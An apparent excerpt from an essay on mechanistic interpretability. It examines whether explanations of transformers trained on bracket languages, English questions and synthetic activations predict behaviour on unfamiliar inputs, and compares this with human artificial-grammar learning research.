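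They are less certain that the problem needs a solution. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets researchers predict and change the network's behavior, and several explanations can do this. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Researchers who want a single explanation could require it to account for all of the network's internal activity, including the parts that a circuit leaves out.

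The rule account of human learning has the same ambiguity, because different diagrams can produce the same strings. In the Reber and Allen grammar, one could split state 1 into two states, one for strings that reach it from the entry and one for strings that reach it from state 2. If both kept state 1's outgoing arrows, the new diagram would accept the same strings as the old one. A person who had learned the new diagram would pass every test of the grammar without having learned the one that Reber and Allen drew.

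A psychologist who only wants to predict which strings a person with perfect memory would accept can use either diagram. But the choice matters if the person forgets one S loop. In the original diagram, MSV and VXSV use the same loop, so the person would reject both. In the new one, the strings use separate loops, so the person could forget the loop for VXSV and still accept MSV.

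## Does an interpretation hold beyond the data it was made on?

Two descriptions of a network, like the two versions of the Reber and Allen diagram, can agree on every input a researcher has tried and still predict different behavior in a new situation. An interpretation is more useful if it also predicts what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on new strings. They trained two-layer transformers on a language with 20 types of bracket and at most ten brackets open at once, then simplified the numbers that determine the second layer's attention.

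With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. It seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed.

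Another simplification made the network look better than it was. Friedman and colleagues forced each position to attend only to the position with the highest attention score. This changed little at the nesting depths seen in training, but on more deeply nested brackets the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original. A researcher who studied either simplified network only on familiar strings would have had no warning of these differences.

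### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained networks to classify strings with one type of bracket. Half of the training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly by checking either the nesting or the counts. They tested the networks on strings that had equal counts but were not properly nested, such as `()))((`.

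| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( | ( |
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts this string because it has three brackets of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because, by the third position, more brackets have closed than opened. Li and colleagues call every position where the running total is below zero a violation, so this string has violations at positions 3, 4 and 5.

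They trained 270 transformers that differed in number of layers (one to three), number of attention heads, starting weights, order of training data and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All of them classified at least 99 per cent of new strings of the familiar kinds correctly, but their answers differed on the 1,000 conflicting strings. Sixty-six networks accepted every one, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 per cent, including three that rejected them all. No one-layer network learned to check nesting. Two-layer networks were the most likely to learn it, while three-layer networks varied widely.

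Eighteen one-layer networks accepted a conflicting string only if it began with an opening bracket. This cue alone would have misclassified half of the illegal training strings, so Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings. A simpler explanation is that these networks required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets as well as an opening bracket at the start. That rule classifies every training string correctly, and it gives the same answers as the first-bracket cue on the conflicting strings because their counts are always equal.

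Such combined rules also make the test easier to pass. The nesting rule rejects every conflicting string, so Li and colleagues measured how closely a network followed the rule by how many of these strings the network rejected. But of all conflicting strings with 20 brackets, 81 per cent start with a closing bracket or end with an opening one. A network that compared the counts and checked both ends would reject all of these without checking the nesting in between. A better test string is `())(()`, which breaks the nesting rule but has equal counts and acceptable ends.

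### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's answers to the conflicting strings from its attention on familiar ones. They looked for heads whose attention at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer, cleanly separated violations from other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both.

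Most of these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head attended more to violations. A sign-matching head attended more to violations only if the string ended on one, and otherwise attended more to the other positions. On `()))((`, which does not end on a violation, a violation-detecting head would attend more to positions 3, 4 and 5, and a sign-matching head would attend more to 1, 2 and 6.

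Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the conflicting strings. A head that separates violations throughout a string must have information about the running total, so these networks probably did more than check the ends. But about a third of the networks that rejected more than half of the conflicting strings had no hierarchical head. They may have used nearly uniform attention, which Wen and colleagues showed can be enough.

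Li and colleagues also tested predictions on networks they had set aside. The table shows how often each method would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. Guessing would score 0.5. In the last column, the networks set aside had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the networks used to fit the method.

| Information used | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
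|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Its depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had seen other networks trained with the same settings could predict a network's rule better from those networks than from its attention, but attention was more useful when the settings were new.

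A second experiment used English questions. A network had to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The main clause's auxiliary verb came first in every training sentence, so a network could learn to move either the main clause's auxiliary or the first one. In the test sentence "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

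Li and colleagues studied 79 networks that differed essentially only in their random seeds. In 59 of them, a head in the first three layers attended to the main auxiliary just before the network produced the question. Their figures imply that about 45 of these 59 networks usually moved the main auxiliary in the test, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The head's presence was thus informative about how a network would do in the test, but far from decisive. The training data also don't justify the head's name, "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", because a head that detected the first auxiliary would have behaved the same way on those data.

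### Predictive heads that do not carry out the rule

To test whether the bracket networks used their hierarchical heads, Li and colleagues made all attention uniform. Networks with heads that detected violations in the conflicting strings then rejected fewer of those strings, as expected if the heads helped to check nesting. But networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, so sign-matching attention seemed to work against the nesting rule, even though it was common in networks that followed the rule. Changing one head at a time gave similar but weaker results. In the question networks, disabling the predictive heads changed the results by less than one percentage point.

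In the bracket comparison, Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on the conflicting strings, but their predictions used behaviour on familiar strings. When they classified heads by the familiar strings instead, disabling either type tended to reduce rejections. The results may differ because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the conflicting ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the heads that predicted the nesting rule also suppressed it.

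Disabling attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and the effects on familiar and conflicting strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who intervened only on familiar strings would have concluded that these patterns hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues argue that a pattern can help predict behaviour without causing it, much as geneticists can link red hair to people's response to painkillers without editing a gene. But they found their correlations by training many networks on the same task, and nobody has hundreds of copies of a large language model trained from different starting points.

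### Predicting a language model's mistakes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers a language model would get right after they changed its prompts in ways that should not matter. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task was to decide whether an item's price lay between two bounds. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent.

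Earlier research had proposed which intermediate results the model computes in this task, and Huang and colleagues located the activity that carries them. Their most successful method then tested each new prompt in three steps:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record this activity.
2. Copy the activity into the model while it processes a familiar prompt that it normally answers correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the proposed mechanism predicts, and repeat with other familiar prompts.

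If the copied activity usually produces the predicted answer, the method predicts that the model answered the new prompt correctly. With the lira sign, it ranked right answers above wrong ones with a score of 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5. The model's confidence and an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt each scored 0.63. Huang and colleagues tested ten such changes across five tasks. Their method did best on eight, but it did worse than the model's confidence (0.86 against 0.93) when they lengthened the prompts in an instruction-following task.

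When Huang and colleagues replaced some of the activity in early layers, the model's answer reliably changed, but that activity poorly predicted whether the answer would be right. The model probably computed these early results correctly even when its answer was wrong, and made the error later.

These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues asked whether a mechanism that solves the task has worked properly on a particular prompt. A researcher who had found the wrong rule would not discover the error with their method. For example, a network's counting mechanism could work perfectly on `()))((` and still accept this illegal string.

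The same approach is spreading to other networks. *Inside-Out* uses circuits in image-recognition transformers to estimate how well the transformers will perform on new kinds of images. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will still solve it after the problem is changed. On a small sample, a probe was right about 58 per cent of the time and a method based on the model's confidence about 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Štefánik and colleagues designed the competition partly because they think tests on planted circuits are too controlled to reveal much about the most capable models.

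### From artificial brackets to real code

Friedman and colleagues checked whether their result held for human-written data. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then simplified one attention head at a time and compared the simplified networks with the originals.

The simplified networks were less faithful to the originals on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. This gap was largest for predictions that depend on a precise earlier position, such as closing brackets and repeated names, and smaller for spaces and keywords. The simplified networks were about as faithful on Java with deeper nesting as on familiar Java, although greater depth had caused clear problems in the artificial language. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in real code, other parts of the context also indicate which bracket comes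 next, so a network can lose some information about nesting and still predict correctly.

An interpretation can fail on an artificial language because the language has removed every cue except the one the interpretation handles badly. The failure is real, but it may rarely matter on natural data. This complicates the view that an interpretation must at least pass synthetic tests.

### Artificial activations made more realistic

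Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made artificial activations more like a language model's. Their benchmark for sparse autoencoders has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. The most common occurs in up to 40 per cent of activations and the rarest in about one in 2,000. The benchmark makes each activation as follows:

1. Choose which features are active, using random numbers that make some features tend to occur together.
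2. Give each active feature a random strength.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too. Only one feature with the same parent can be active at a time, and its strength depends on the parent's.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, add the results together and add a fixed offset.

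On average, 34 features are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents. They used fewer latents than there are features because autoencoders for language models are thought to have the same shortfall.

The results reproduced several patterns seen in language models. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general features before specific ones, recovered the planted features best but reconstructed activations poorly. Two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, performed about equally well. With more latents active, they missed fewer occurrences of a feature but raised more false alarms. Even the best autoencoder detected features less well than probes trained with labels, scoring about 0.88 against 0.97 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

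The benchmark also helped explain a failure of matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose one latent at a time, subtract its contribution from the activation, and fit the next latent to what remains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. As the number fell, the planted features overlapped more, and the other autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately. Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed them more accurately but recovered the features less well. They were evidently using accidental overlaps between features to imitate the activations. Researchers could not have established this on a language model, because its true features are unknown and their overlap can't be adjusted.

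The benchmark reproduces known behaviour, which is evidence that it is realistic in some relevant ways. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included correlations and hierarchy because earlier research had linked both to problems with autoencoders, so some of the agreement is unsurprising. They also acknowledge that real networks may have "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include. A new prediction, later confirmed on language models, would be stronger evidence.

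They argue that an autoencoder that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model, because the benchmark guarantees that activations are sums of features, as autoencoders assume. They conclude that the bottleneck is autoencoders and their training, not this assumption. The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second does not follow, because autoencoders could have faults of their own and also rest on a wrong assumption about language models.

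### From planted circuits to Llama

The study by Khan and colleagues directly compares planted circuits with one from an ordinary language model, which is rarely done. The table shows how well agents based on three of the language models explained the Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components explained correctly | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
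| Components explained partly correctly | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Gemini gave the best explanations of the planted circuits but by far the worst explanations of the Llama circuit. It often assumed that a component helped produce the answer because its activity was correlated with the answer. The Llama circuit contains components that look important in this way but have little effect when researchers intervene on them. It also has heads that can compensate for each other. In the planted circuits, every component the agents had to explain had a role in the program, so an agent could do well without considering that a component might do nothing.

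One circuit with ten components is too little evidence to rank the three models, but the reversal shows that success on planted circuits can depend on an approach that fails on a natural one.

### Do artificial grammars resemble natural languages?

Psychologists have long had the same worry about their own experiments. *Are Human Learners Capable of Learning Arbitrary Language Structures* defends artificial grammars because they separate factors that occur together in natural languages and avoid interference from word meanings and frequencies. *Can adults learn L2 grammar after prolonged exposure under incidental conditions?* also values this control, but warns that results from such simplified material may not hold for natural languages.

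*Syntactic learning by mere exposure* suggests one reason why. Experiments typically repeat a few words or phrases many times within minutes, which never happens in ordinary life. People might therefore learn particular items and fewer general patterns than they would from natural language, though the paper also allows for the opposite.

Some evidence suggests that learning an artificial language is related to learning a natural one. *Neural Pattern Similarity in the Left IFG and Fusiform* cites Ettlinger and colleagues' finding of high positive correlations between how well people learn the two. According to *Which Cognitive Factors Predict L2 Grammar Learning*, many studies have found that the brain mechanisms for learning artificial grammars partly overlap with those for learning a second language's grammar. Neither finding shows that people acquire the same kind of knowledge in both cases.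 People with good memories might do well at both tasks while learning fragments in one and grammar in the other.

*Second Language Processing Shows Increased Native-Like Neural Responses* reports closer agreement, with artificial languages producing the same neural patterns as natural ones. But it distinguishes artificial languages, which have meaningful words and which people learn to speak and understand, from artificial grammars, whose strings have no meaning and aren't used to communicate. This evidence therefore supports experiments with small invented languages more than it supports Reber's experiments with strings of consonants.

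Results also vary among artificial grammars. *Does complexity matter?* (Schiff and Katan, 2014) combined 56 experiments that used ten finite-state grammars and found that people's accuracy was correlated with the grammar's complexity. It measured complexity by topological entropy, which describes how fast the number of possible sequences grows with length. If each extra letter doubles the number, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Schiff and Katan left out some of the most complex grammars because they could not calculate the entropy. If accuracy varies with complexity even among such small grammars, researchers can't assume that a result will hold for something as complex as English.

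### What a synthetic language needs to share with natural data

A synthetic language needs to share only the properties of natural language that affect whether an interpretability tool succeeds. Word meanings, for example, may not affect whether a tool can find the attention head that matches brackets. The studies above suggest several properties that may matter.

| Property of natural data or networks | How it could mislead a tool | How to add it to a testbed |
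|---|---|---|
| Several cues point to the same answer | The network may not need the mechanism the tool describes | Let a nearby letter predict the closing bracket some of the time |
| Some items are much rarer than others | The tool may find only common features | Make some brackets or phrases rare |
| Features occur together or depend on each other | The tool may merge them into one | Make some phrases appear only inside others |
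| Components duplicate each other or only correlate with the answer | The tool may miss real parts or explain idle ones | Plant backup components and components with no effect |

Researchers can test whether each property matters by varying it and keeping the rest of the language the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with artificial activations. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but made the latents slightly worse at detecting single features, so a benchmark without correlations would overstate how well latents detect them. The ranking of the autoencoder designs changed less than their scores. Matryoshka autoencoders usually recovered features best, and matching pursuit usually reconstructed activations best. But when the strength of each feature varied a lot, a standard design called L1 matched the planted directions most closely. A benchmark's rankings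 may therefore carry over to other data better than its exact scores, though not to every kind of data.

The next step would be to rank several tools on the synthetic language and again on networks trained on natural text. Nobody knows the true mechanisms of those networks, but researchers can still score a tool by how well it predicts a network's mistakes on new inputs, as Huang and colleagues did, or the effects of untried interventions. If the rankings agree across many tasks, a tool's success on the synthetic language is informative about its performance on natural text. Khan and colleagues' results show why one natural circuit is not enough for this comparison.

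Researchers could also put an artificial rule inside natural text by inserting invented marker words into English stories, with each opening marker matched by a closing one in nested order. They would know this rule exactly, while the network would have to learn it alongside ordinary English. They could then train a second network on the markers alone and apply the same interpretability tool to both. If the tool found the mechanism that matches markers only in the second network, they could add features of English to the marker-only data one at a time, such as uneven word frequencies or helpful context, until the tool failed there too.
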